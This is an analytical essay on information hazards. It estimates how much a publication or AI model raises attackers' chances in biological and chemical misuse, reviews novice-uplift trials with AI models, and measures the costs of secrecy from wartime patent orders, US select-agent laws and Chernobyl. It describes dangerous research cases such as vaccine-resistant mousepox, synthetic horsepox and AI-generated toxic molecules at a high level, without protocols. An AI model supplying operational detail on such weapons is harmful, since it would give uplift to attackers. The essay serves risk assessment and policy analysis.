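Removing an obstacle multiplies the risk of harm by one divided by an attacker's present chance of getting past it. A publication that supplies all the missing knowledge therefore raises the risk by a quarter if the attacker had an 80% chance of acquiring that knowledge anyway, and multiplies it by 20 if the chance was 5%. Information that helps with a stage most attackers would pass anyway can add little to the risk.

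A small proportional increase in risk can still be worth preventing. In the first case the publication adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk, which is five times the break-even figure of 2 in 100,000 from the earlier example. Anyone who argues that a paper would raise the risk "by only a quarter" also needs to give the starting risk.

Some information helps with more than one stage. Suppose an AI system makes the first attacker certain to have the knowledge and also doubles their chance of having the skill, from 5% to 10%, by helping them correct mistakes. The yearly chance then rises to 10 in 10,000, two and a half times the original figure.

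The stages also differ between attackers. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) point out in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that even with perfect knowledge, only a state or something like one could build a nuclear weapon, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in banking software. An analyst has to run the calculation separately for states, trained groups and lone amateurs, then add up the results.

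Intent is probably the hardest stage to estimate. Most of the Swiss life scientists who took part in the project behind *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* thought that misuse of biological material was very unlikely compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. But publicity can change intent. According to Lewis and colleagues, American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a biological programme.

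### What the attacker could have had anyway

Uplift is how much the information adds to what an attacker can do, so an estimate has to start from what the attacker could do without it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a ladder on which an attacker already has some rungs, an AI system adds others, and the rest are still missing. A text that supplies only a rung the attacker already has provides no uplift, however alarming it looks.

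Some of the information that a would-be attacker lacks will eventually become available whatever the decision-maker does. If another laboratory would publish the same result in two years, a restriction that lowers the chance of harm by 1 in 10,000 a year does so only for those two years, for a total reduction of about 2 in 10,000.

How soon an attacker would make a discovery independently depends on who the attacker is. Publishing an easy discovery does little to help a sophisticated weapons programme, which probably knows it already or soon will. Lewis and colleagues therefore think defenders may gain more from wide sharing when such programmes are the main worry. When the worry is a large number of unskilled people, publishing even an easy discovery can be risky, because many of them would never have made it themselves.

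The choice of baseline can determine whether information appears to increase the risk of harm. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, some with the AI developer's new Beam model and others with Kimi K3, which was already available. The trial was too small for a statistically significant result and involved no laboratory work, but comparing Beam with an available model suits the question of whether releasing Beam would add to the danger.

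Comparing each release only with the one before would be a poor way to judge AI development as a whole. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 10% over the previous one, every developer could truthfully report a small uplift, but the risk would end up 2.6 times as high as at the start. Measuring the total increase requires a fixed baseline, such as an internet search without AI.

### Disputed discoveries

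To handle dangerous biological information, Lewis and colleagues propose that scientists and their overseers try to anticipate the hazard before the work begins, consider how much the result would help both good and bad actors, and disclose the result in the way that most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones.

For the second step, they compare a weapon to a puzzle. One piece is less dangerous when many others are still missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most dangerous. That piece may be a technique with many ordinary uses rather than a striking experimental result. Its importance can also change, for example if a technique the attack depends on is about to become much cheaper.

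The experiment that produced vaccine-resistant mousepox shows how experts can agree on the facts and still disagree about uplift. Another group at the same Australian institution thought the result was predictable. If so, a state weapons programme could have predicted it too and would have gained little from the paper, though a less expert group might have gained more. The Australian government put most weight on the warning that other scientists might make the same change to a contagious virus without realising what they could create. Some experts also credit the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs, since it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough. Lewis and colleagues nevertheless think the case for disclosure had to meet a high standard, because the worst outcome was a vaccine-resistant smallpox and the finding supplied a large part of the knowledge needed to make it.

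Lewis and colleagues lean towards publication in the case of botulinum toxin H. In 2013 researchers reported this new type of the poison, which existing antitoxins did not neutralise. The journal agreed to leave out the genetic sequence because there was no known antitoxin, but the omission also kept most other laboratories from working on one. When some of those laboratories eventually received the bacteria, their findings contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. The secrecy had made it harder to discover that the danger was smaller than it seemed. Even if the claims had been right, Lewis and colleagues say, the worst case was a new terror weapon rather than a global catastrophe, and terrorists would have needed considerable sophistication to turn the sequence into a weapon.

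In 2018 the virologists Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans reported that they had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA in order to develop a better smallpox vaccine. The result suggested that someone might one day make smallpox itself without access to the existing stocks. Critics said that the paper made this more practical, and they doubted the benefit because safer smallpox vaccines already existed. Defenders replied that specialists already expected the approach to work because other scientists had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. In Bostrom's terms, the idea hazard already existed by 2018, and the dispute was mainly about how much the details and the successful demonstration added to it.

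In 2022, scientists at a small American company set their drug-discovery software to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. It proposed 40,000 in six hours, including known nerve agents. The scientists did not make any of the molecules, and their toxicity was a prediction. Chemists have known of extremely lethal nerve agents for decades, so an attacker would already have had candidates to choose from. The attacker would also still have had to obtain ingredients and carry out dangerous chemistry. The main reason to expect the software to give an attacker some help is that a new molecule might not appear on official control lists. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), a Japanese article on AI and biological weapons, reports that quite a few scientists consider existing safeguards sufficient.

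### Why a recipe may not be enough

If attackers mostly fail for lack of skill, publications matter less than they seem to. The best evidence for this comes from weapons programmes that had all the written knowledge they could want. Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes how a Soviet institute in Russia designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team of the original scientists came to work with them, and adapting the process to the site took three more years of experiments. A Soviet smallpox weapon also needed its designers on site.

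The protocols lacked tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain by practice and that a written text does not pass on. Some of it belongs to individuals, who may not notice they are doing anything special. Some belongs to a team and is lost when the members part, and some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. Secret programmes are bad at building any of this knowledge because the precautions that hide them also hinder learning.

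The American and Soviet programmes both had contamination problems they could not overcome, and agents that failed partway through development. Kathleen Vogel, who has studied weapons programmes and civilian laboratories, found that published procedures leave out much of what makes the work succeed. Even the 2002 poliovirus synthesis relied on craft skills that the paper describing it did not convey.

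The cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and years in which to work, yet its biological attacks in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. Its deadly attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 used a chemical weapon, sarin. The case is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge than it appears, because the anthrax the cult released was a harmless vaccine strain, and better skill alone would not have made that attack work.

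The Soviet cases are also limited because they concern military weapons that factories had to produce reliably and in quantity. An attacker with a contagious agent might need much less, and the Soviet factory eventually succeeded. The history supports a low figure for skill in the chain, especially for newcomers, but it doesn't show how low the figure should be for a smaller attack.

### Whether AI can supply the skill

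People have predicted since the 1980s that one new technology after another would let amateurs make biological weapons. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a 2014 critique, listed the idea among the field's myths. It quoted a 2003 article that opened by saying the home molecular laboratory was "not far off". AI systems do differ from earlier tools in that they can answer questions while the work is going on.

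Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that much supposedly tacit knowledge can be put into words, citing a Norwegian terrorist who carried out difficult chemistry to build a bomb. They also report that three AI models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and they conclude that such models could already guide a motivated user. However, they tested the models' instructions without testing whether a novice could follow them. Ouagrham-Gormley expects novices to struggle because they cannot spot errors in the instructions or adapt correct ones to local conditions.

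In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, with colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, object to treating tacit knowledge as a single obstacle. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing a new kind of failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, which thousands of students learn every year. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which skills a particular attack requires.

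Machines may also replace some hands-on work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a Chinese laboratory in which AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and run the equipment. People built it, restocked it and dealt with some breakdowns, and the demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, not living cells. Nobody has measured how much such a laboratory would help a novice.

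### Testing novices on computers and in the laboratory

Researchers can measure part of the uplift by giving one group AI and another only the internet. Several early trials found no significant difference between the groups. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, lists two such trials from 2024, one with 15 teams and one with 30 experts. Those results are outdated because they come from much older models. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the evaluator METR (2026).

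Two studies from February 2026 tested whether AI with scores like that helps beginners, and their results seem to conflict. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from non-scientific fields alternated between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, each worked under just one of these conditions. AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

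The study reports this as a 4.16-fold improvement (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4.

Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four question sets with an expert comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. On many sets, the AI models did better alone than with a novice's help.

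AI did not help novices with one set of virology problems, on which they scored 58% without it and 53% with it. All of them had received the key scientific paper, so there was less for AI to find. The result is weak evidence, because some instructions were missing by mistake and some models refused to answer. Still, it is what one would expect if much of the uplift came from finding public information.

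*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety filters off. For eight weeks they worked in a real laboratory, without human guidance, on tasks that modelled making a virus, using one that does not cause disease. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

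The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. People with AI also got further through most of the procedures. The results of an earlier ten-person pilot, which the *Threshold Exceedance Framework* also lists, tended to favour AI, but that study was also too small to be conclusive.

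### Why the results differ

The laboratory trial itself required people to complete several stages. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. Few people in either group completed the other core tasks, so this gain hardly affected the number who completed all three. The computer study scored each problem separately, so failure on one problem did not affect the measured benefit on another.

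Unlike the computer problems, the laboratory work also required participants to handle equipment and judge by eye whether cells were healthy, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This fits Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. But more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. That supports Jia and colleagues on the basic skills, though the low completion rates suggest that combining those skills is much harder.

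Bad advice was another obstacle. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. On one core task, the original count suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen suitable materials and only 12 of them succeeded, which pointed to poor laboratory skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on step was up to 41%, not 21%.

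Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled these participants. A new trial might therefore find more uplift, but the people who chose wrongly might have failed later anyway for other reasons.

For two more reasons, it is unclear whether the trial should raise or lower estimates of real danger. It left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one project, all of which would stop many novices. But it also tested only novices, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training may gain more because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. In September 2026 Anthropic reported blocking five worrying uses of its Claude chatbot for biological research, and Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that those users were scientists.

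### From a trial to a risk

Decision-makers need to know how much the chance of catastrophe changes, but a trial measures only success at a task. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to estimate that change from a trial's results. Before seeing the laboratory results, these participants gave a median forecast of 27% for the AI group's success rate, about five times the true figure. Virologists overestimated it by more than forecasters with good track records did.

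The same people estimated the chance that human action, deliberate or accidental, would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%, which rose to 0.7% when they imagined a future trial in which AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%.

A fivefold gain in skill little more than doubled the forecast risk. That makes sense if much of the risk comes from laboratory accidents and from people who already have the skill. If the risk from those sources stays the same, the two medians imply that about a third of the original risk rises in proportion to novices' success.

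For an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, an extra 0.4 percentage points means 400 expected deaths a year, twice the harm done by the restriction in the earlier example. The restriction would be worthwhile if it prevented more than half of that increase. But a quarter of the original forecasts were at or below 0.005%. From that starting point, the same proportional rise would mean only about 7 expected deaths a year, and the restriction would do far more harm than good. The forecasts moved closer together after the participants saw the trial's results and one another's answers.

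## Measuring what restriction costs research and invention

The threshold rule compares the fall in risk with C, the yearly harm caused by the restriction. The examples so far assumed that C was 200 deaths a year, but a real decision-maker has to estimate it.

### Why the losses are hard to see

A scientist who drops an idea because of the paperwork rarely tells anyone, so a funding agency can count the proposals it rejects but not the ones that were never written. If a government keeps an invention secret, other inventors do not know about it and cannot report that they lost the chance to build on it.

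Researchers who still work under the rules are best placed to describe how the rules hinder research, but they may exaggerate because they want lighter rules. However, a survey of them also leaves out everyone who quit or never started, so it may miss the largest losses. In *Pathogen Security*, Morse (2015) notes that many of the alleged drawbacks of American pathogen controls rest on anecdotes. Morse also has a stake in the question, because he helped design the first of those controls at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

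Restrictions can impose several kinds of cost:

- Delay postpones whatever good the research would have done. Lisa Hensley, a US Army virologist, told Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, that in 1998 it took about a month to get clearance for a maximum-containment laboratory. After the rules tightened, newcomers waited six to nine months just to enter the less strict laboratory where they would train.
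- Dearer work means less research for the same money. In a survey from 2004 and 2005 that Morse cites, about 40% of researchers on regulated pathogens said they had used research funds to pay for required security upgrades.
- Lost follow-on discoveries are the ones that other people would have made if they had been able to see a result and build on it.
- People leave the field. More than one prominent scientist publicly gave up work on regulated pathogens rather than meet the new legal requirements. Their tacit knowledge goes with them.
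- A chilling effect is lawful and useful work that people avoid because they fear breaking a rule or cannot tell what it covers. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes fear among leading American biologists after the first prosecutions. One defendant was a graduate student who had kept anthrax samples instead of destroying them.
- Poorer institutions may drop out, because a small college cannot spread the price of guards and locks over many projects. According to Brickley, in *Sweeping controls on select agents*, the CDC's revised pathogen rule was expected to cost each affected institution between $23,400 and $730,400 in its first year.

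These losses overlap, so adding up separate estimates can count the same loss twice. For example, a laboratory that pays its staff while they wait for clearance loses both time and money. The list applies equally to a virologist whose project stops under gain-of-function rules and to a chemist whose question an AI model refuses. It leaves out accidents that secrecy causes, which are a separate harm.

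### What a good measurement needs

To measure any of these harms, researchers need an outcome they can count, such as papers, patents or months of waiting. Counts are only a rough guide to value, since one vaccine may matter more than a hundred minor papers.

Studies of a restriction's effects also need a comparison group that the restriction did not affect. Suppose a restricted field published 100 papers a year before a rule and 80 a year after it, while a similar unrestricted field went from 100 to 90. Comparing the restricted field only with its own past would attribute the loss of 20 papers a year to the rule. But the unrestricted field lost 10 papers a year without the rule, so about 10 of the 20 would probably have disappeared anyway.

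The remaining 10 are the effect of the rule only if nothing else affected only the restricted field. That is often doubtful, because governments tend to impose restrictions during a war or after an attack, when they also change what they fund. Officials also tend to restrict the most important work, so restricted research can look more productive than the rest even if the restriction harms it.

### Eleven thousand secret inventions

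The Second World War provided something close to an experiment in restricting inventions. In July 1940 Congress authorised the US Patent Office to keep an invention secret, and withhold the patent, if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) traces what happened to the inventions and the firms that owned them. The office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders, covering about one in 25 applications. Radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber were among the fields it restricted most.

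The office issued an order as soon as a reviewing agency asked for one. Inventors could not appeal, and anyone who disobeyed risked up to two years in prison. Lifting an order early required all the agencies to agree, and an official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave it in place. Then, on 30 November 1945, the government lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once. Fewer than 800 stayed in force, mostly on nuclear energy.

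The mass release allows a fairer comparison. Secrecy ended on the same day for most inventions, whatever their merits, so an application from 1940 usually stayed secret far longer than one from 1945. Secrecy roughly doubled the time the office took to grant a patent filed in 1940, adding about two and a half years, but made no measurable difference for patents filed in 1945.

Gross used the reviewing agencies' archives to identify 8,475 of the secret applications. The archives also listed about 19,000 applications that officials had evaluated but not made secret. More than 13,000 of these became patents, which gave Gross a second comparison group in addition to ordinary patents from the same field and year.

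The second group is important because officials had picked out valuable inventions to keep secret. Later patents cited these more than one and a half times as often as a typical patent of the same field and year, so anyone who compared the two directly might conclude that secrecy helped.

### Firms that left their fields

Gross compared how likely firms were to patent in the same field before and after the war. The table shows the estimated change in that likelihood, in percentage points, for a firm whose wartime applications in a field all became secret, relative to a firm with hardly any secret applications in that field.

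| | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | −27 | −30 | −25 |
| No wartime government research contract | −40 | −38 | −26 |
| Wartime government research contract | +12 | +9 | +3 |
| Fewer than 20 pre-war patents | −67 | −65 | −40 |
| 20 or more pre-war patents | −22 | −18 | −18 |

The estimates for contractors and for larger firms are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Contractors had a government customer and could ask permission to share a secret invention with military suppliers. Other firms often had no way to earn money from their secret inventions. National Cash Register risked losing its British patent rights unless it pursued an application there, which the American secrecy order forbade.

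Some firms stopped patenting altogether, mainly those with the highest shares of secret work. The effect was largest for firms whose pre-war patents all lay in one field. For them, the extreme case of having every wartime application made secret lowered the chance of patenting anything in the early 1950s by an estimated 85 percentage points.

The retreat lasted 15 years after the mass release. Gross suggests that firms that had moved their research elsewhere found it expensive to move back, or feared more secrecy orders after Congress extended the policy into peacetime. They may instead have kept inventing but relied on trade secrets rather than patents. Gross thinks this less likely, because large firms would then have reacted more strongly than small ones. Even if it were true, the public would have lost the disclosure that patents provide.

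The most affected firms may instead have been doing military work that ended with the war. The contractors did not retreat, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

### A missing generation of inventions

Gross measured follow-on invention by counting citations from later patents. Patent examiners added most of these citations, so they show which inventions were closely related, not which patents the later inventors had read.

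Among firms without government contracts, secret patents filed in 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely ever to be cited than patents that officials had evaluated and left open. Secret patents filed in 1945 were 6.4 points more likely to be cited than the open ones, which would be expected if officials had selected the more important inventions. The difference between the 1940 patents, which were kept secret for longer, and the 1945 patents was therefore 12.9 points. In the sample, 86% of patents received at least one citation.

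Two checks support the view that secrecy caused this difference. Patents that officials had evaluated but not made secret showed no similar change between 1940 and 1945. Secrecy also had no effect on how often firms cited their own earlier patents, which makes sense because they already knew about those inventions.

However, the effect disappeared when Gross analyzed contractors and other firms together. The evidence for lost follow-on work therefore comes from firms that had less opportunity to share their inventions, and it should not be applied to every form of secrecy.

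Patents kept secret briefly were more likely than those kept secret for a long time to be cited by inventions filed three or four years later, but the gap then faded. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but did not make people permanently forget the original ideas.

Because the Patent Office only began printing citations in 1947, Gross also traced new technical words that first appeared in patent titles during the war. Words from inventions kept secret for a long time spread less in later patents. This agrees with the citation results, although fewer than 100 of the words came from secret patents.

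Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched five Du Pont chemical catalogues for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. A typical edition listed about 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never evaluated, but the 1944 and 1946 editions listed almost none of the terms from secret patents. By 1949 there was no significant difference. Customers may have lost less than Du Pont did, since other firms might have sold substitutes.

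### The secrecy worked

The secrecy orders seem to have achieved their purpose. Until 1945, the use of words from secret patents, such as "radar" and "fission", rose no faster in open patents and scanned books than the use of words from other patents. Once the orders ended, use of these words jumped and stayed high. Words from applications that officials had evaluated but left open showed no such jump in books.

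This test covers only published text. A spy could have obtained an invention without leaving a trace in print, and other wartime security measures also helped keep these words out of circulation. The test also does not show how much the secrecy helped the war effort, so it provides only part of an estimate of Δp.

The total cost is also unknown. The fields with the highest rates of secrecy grew faster than others after the war, which suggests that the damage to invention as a whole may have been limited. But those fields were already growing faster before the war, and there is no good comparison group for an entire economy. Some large firms may have gained because secrecy held back their rivals. If so, the losses of the affected firms overstate the loss to society.

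### Secrecy in peacetime

The Patent Office still issues secrecy orders, but far fewer. Between 2005 and 2015 it issued 1,171 orders and received 5.8 million applications, or about one order per 5,000 applications. In *Do patents enable disclosure?* (2024), De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri used matching at two levels to estimate the effect of orders under the peacetime law. Secrecy was associated with far fewer follow-on inventions, whether measured by citations or by the similarity of patent texts. The shortfall continued after secrecy ended, and they too describe a "lost generation" of inventions.

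Two different methods give similar results for different periods, which is reassuring. But matching can only account for differences that researchers can observe. If officials tend to choose inventions with few civilian uses, those inventions would attract less follow-on work even without an order.

*Patent Publication And Technology Spillovers* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2018) examines a US law that made patent applications public sooner. Under the law, the Patent Office publishes applications filed from 29 November 2000 onwards after 18 months. Inventors could previously keep an application secret until the office granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average, so the law cut the period of secrecy by about two years. Gross lists this research among studies that found benefits from greater disclosure, including more patenting, citations and licensing.

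Some legal scholars doubt that patents teach people much. Lawyers draft them to reveal as little as possible, and inventors have reasons to avoid reading them. But besides withholding a document, a secrecy order stops the owner from discussing, licensing or openly selling the invention. The wartime losses are therefore a poor guide to the harm a mild restriction would do, such as removing a few details from a paper.

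### The price of anthrax and Ebola research

The best-known attempt to measure such costs in biology concerns two US laws passed after the 2001 attacks. The Patriot Act barred certain people from possessing listed pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 led to rules on registration, security and background checks for laboratories and their staff. These laws govern materials rather than publications, but scientists who study a pathogen usually need access to both.

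In 2010, Dias, Elizabeth Casman and colleagues compared the number of research papers per million dollars of US funding before and after 2002. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the laws do not cover. The first two columns below show their figures as Morse reports them, and the other columns are calculated from those figures.

| | Papers per $1 million, before | Papers per $1 million, after | Cost per paper, before | Cost per paper, after | Rise in cost | Rise relative to *Klebsiella* |
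|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7 times | 3.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5 times | 1 |

Casman told Grant that research had become perhaps five times as expensive for anthrax and two times as expensive for Ebola. These increases include a general rise in the cost of research. Papers on *Klebsiella*, which the laws did not cover, also became about 1.5 times as expensive. Dividing by that increase leaves a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

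If the laws caused all of the remaining increase, a given sum bought about 73% fewer anthrax papers and 34% fewer Ebola papers than it would have without them. Rounding alone makes these figures imprecise. A result of 3 papers per million dollars could mean anything from 2.5 to 3.5, so the unadjusted increase for anthrax could be anywhere from 4.9-fold to 6.8-fold.

### Why the corrected figures are still uncertain

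Funding for anthrax and Ebola research surged after 2001, as the rules tightened. When a field suddenly receives much more money, some of it goes to buildings, equipment and training before any papers appear, and the additional projects may be less productive than existing ones. Either effect would raise the cost per paper even without new laws, so *Klebsiella* is a suitable control only if its funding changed in a similar way.

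The type of research may also have changed. Morse points out that Dias and colleagues did not account for this, or for the rising price of laboratory animals and of animal studies under high containment. Universities were also asking scientists to pay more of their salaries from grants, but this would have affected *Klebsiella* research too, so the control may already allow for some of the effect.

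In *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*, Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues (2012) describe how testing vaccines and drugs for official approval competes with basic research in maximum-containment laboratories. Such tests need more staff and documentation. A programme that switched from basic research to these tests might publish fewer papers per dollar while coming closer to a usable vaccine.

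Shurtleff and colleagues also show how hard it is to separate the delays caused by security from those caused by safety. Security background investigations took between 3 and 24 months. But researchers also had to work in sealed, air-fed suits, which slowed every task and would be needed even if nobody feared terrorism.

The difference between the two pathogens is another reason for doubt. Anthrax and Ebola researchers faced the same laws, yet the adjusted rise was 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. Ebola laboratories may already have had such strict precautions that the laws added little, or the funding surge may have affected anthrax more because it was used in the 2001 attacks. The data do not show which explanation is right.

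### More papers and more newcomers

Dias and colleagues found that the yearly number of papers on both pathogens rose markedly after the laws took effect. New scientists also entered the field, even after allowing for the extra funding, although many did not stay. There was no similar influx or turnover among *Klebsiella* researchers. Morse suggests that some of those who left may have been graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees.

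The number of organisations taking part also increased, so there was little sign that the laws had concentrated research in a few rich institutions. The laws could still have driven out some poorer laboratories while the total grew.

The effect on international collaboration was mixed. Joint papers by American and foreign scientists increased for Ebola but decreased for anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. That decrease is surprising because the law regulates possession of such bacteria. Most of the scientists whom Dias and colleagues interviewed thought collaboration had increased since 2002, but they found it slower and more tedious, especially when sending organisms abroad. Hensley told Grant that her laboratory had spent nine months trying to obtain from Germany a virus sample taken from an American soldier whom the virus had killed.

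Growth does not prove that the laws were harmless, since the extra money might have produced even more research without them. Researchers could better separate the two effects by comparing work on each virus before and after officials added it to the list with work on similar unlisted viruses. Officials added pathogens at different times, including the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus in 2005 and the SARS coronavirus in 2013, years after the funding surge began. Germany, which did not pass new biosecurity laws after 2001, might provide another comparison.

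In a survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators said that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the background check as the most effective part of the system. Many also worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers. Casman mainly objected to the paperwork, such as recording precise volumes when moving samples between containers within a laboratory. A thief could grow a new culture from a tiny amount of bacteria, so such records probably add little security. Dropping them could lower C with almost no effect on Δp.

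### From lost research to a yearly cost

To compare lost papers and patents with deaths, a decision-maker still has to estimate what the lost research would have achieved. Suppose a restriction lasts ten years and delays one vaccine by two and a half years. If the vaccine would save 400 lives a year, the delay causes 1,000 deaths, and C is 1,000 deaths divided by ten years, or 100 deaths a year.

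That figure assumes the research was certain to succeed. If the chance of success was 50%, C falls to 50 deaths a year. If an unrestricted laboratory abroad would also have supplied an equally good vaccine after one year, the restriction would delay the benefits by one year instead of two and a half, and C would fall further, to 20 deaths a year.

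## Counting the harm that secrecy itself causes

Even a restriction that works as planned can delay a vaccine. A restriction can also help cause a disaster by withholding information from people who could have used it to prevent one. In the threshold rule, this second harm belongs in Δq, the rise in the yearly chance of catastrophe, not in C.

### Who needs the same facts as the attacker

Someone who wants to release poison gas from a chemical plant needs to know which tank would do the most damage. So do the engineer who could replace that tank, the fire brigade, and the families who live downwind. Withholding this information hinders the attacker, but it also hinders the people trying to prevent a release or prepare for one.

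Secrecy hides a fact from neighbours more effectively than from attackers. An attacker will go looking for it, perhaps for months, but a neighbour has no reason to look for a danger that nobody has mentioned. Accidents also happen whether or not anyone has read about them, so a weak valve can still fail when secrecy has kept people from finding out that it is weak.

Secrecy causes only part of the harm that follows it, because a defender who has the facts can still fail. Suppose a plant has a fault, kept secret from its manager, that creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal explosion each year. If someone told the manager about the fault, there would be an 80% chance that the manager understood it, then a 50% chance of having the money and authority to repair it, and then a 50% chance of finishing in time. Telling the manager would prevent 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%, of such explosions, so secrecy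 adds 1 in 5,000 to the yearly risk. Secrecy makes people safer only if it lowers the yearly chance of an equally deadly attack by more than that.

These figures are invented, and real cases rarely include any. But the cases can show who lacked which fact and whether those people would have acted on it.

### Chernobyl's control rods

Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. By August the Soviet authorities had reported 31 deaths and the evacuation of 135,000 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*.

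Operators shut down a reactor by dropping in control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by an expert group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains why this could go wrong in the RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When an operator fully raised one of these rods, 1.25 metres of water lay beneath the graphite. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so when the rod began to fall and the graphite pushed the water out, the reaction in the bottom of the core sped up. If nearly all the rods were up, an emergency shutdown could begin by raising the power.

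Engineers detected this effect in late 1983 while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and Chernobyl's own Unit 4. The chief design engineer informed the other RBMK plants, promised to correct the design, and recommended a limit on how many rods operators could fully raise. The correction never came, and the plants never adopted the limit. Many people apparently thought the dangerous conditions would not arise. Neglect explains this part of the story more than secrecy does.

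The failure to share information did more damage after an earlier accident, at a reactor of the same type in Leningrad in 1975. The organisations that ran the plants exchanged so little information that the staff at Chernobyl did not know what had caused it. They did receive a rule about the "reactivity margin", roughly the number of control rods' worth of absorbing power still in the core. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that operators needed the chief engineer's permission to continue below 26 rods and had to shut down below 15. He said the staff thought the rule was there to help them keep the power even across the core. Dyatlov was in charge of the test that ended in the explosion, so he had a motive to shift the blame, but the IAEA also concluded that the operators did not know how much the margin mattered for safety.

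Calculations after the accident showed that an emergency shutdown with a margin of about 30 rods slowed the reaction strongly from the start, but with a margin of 7 it sped the reaction up for the first eight seconds. On the night of the accident the operators let the margin fall below 15. They knew the rule but not the reason for it, and people are more likely to bend a rule that seems to be about smooth running than one they know keeps an emergency shutdown from speeding up the reaction.

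Missing information was only part of the cause, however. The instruments that calculated the margin were about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. The operators had also changed the test plan on the spot, although the reactor was in a very different state from the one the plan required. A pump failure or a burst fuel channel could have set off much the same accident, and the IAEA's experts doubted that anyone would ever know for certain whether the falling rods were the final trigger. If the operators had understood the margin, they would probably have kept more rods in the core, but the reactor would still have been unstable and the regulator too weak to make the designers fix it.

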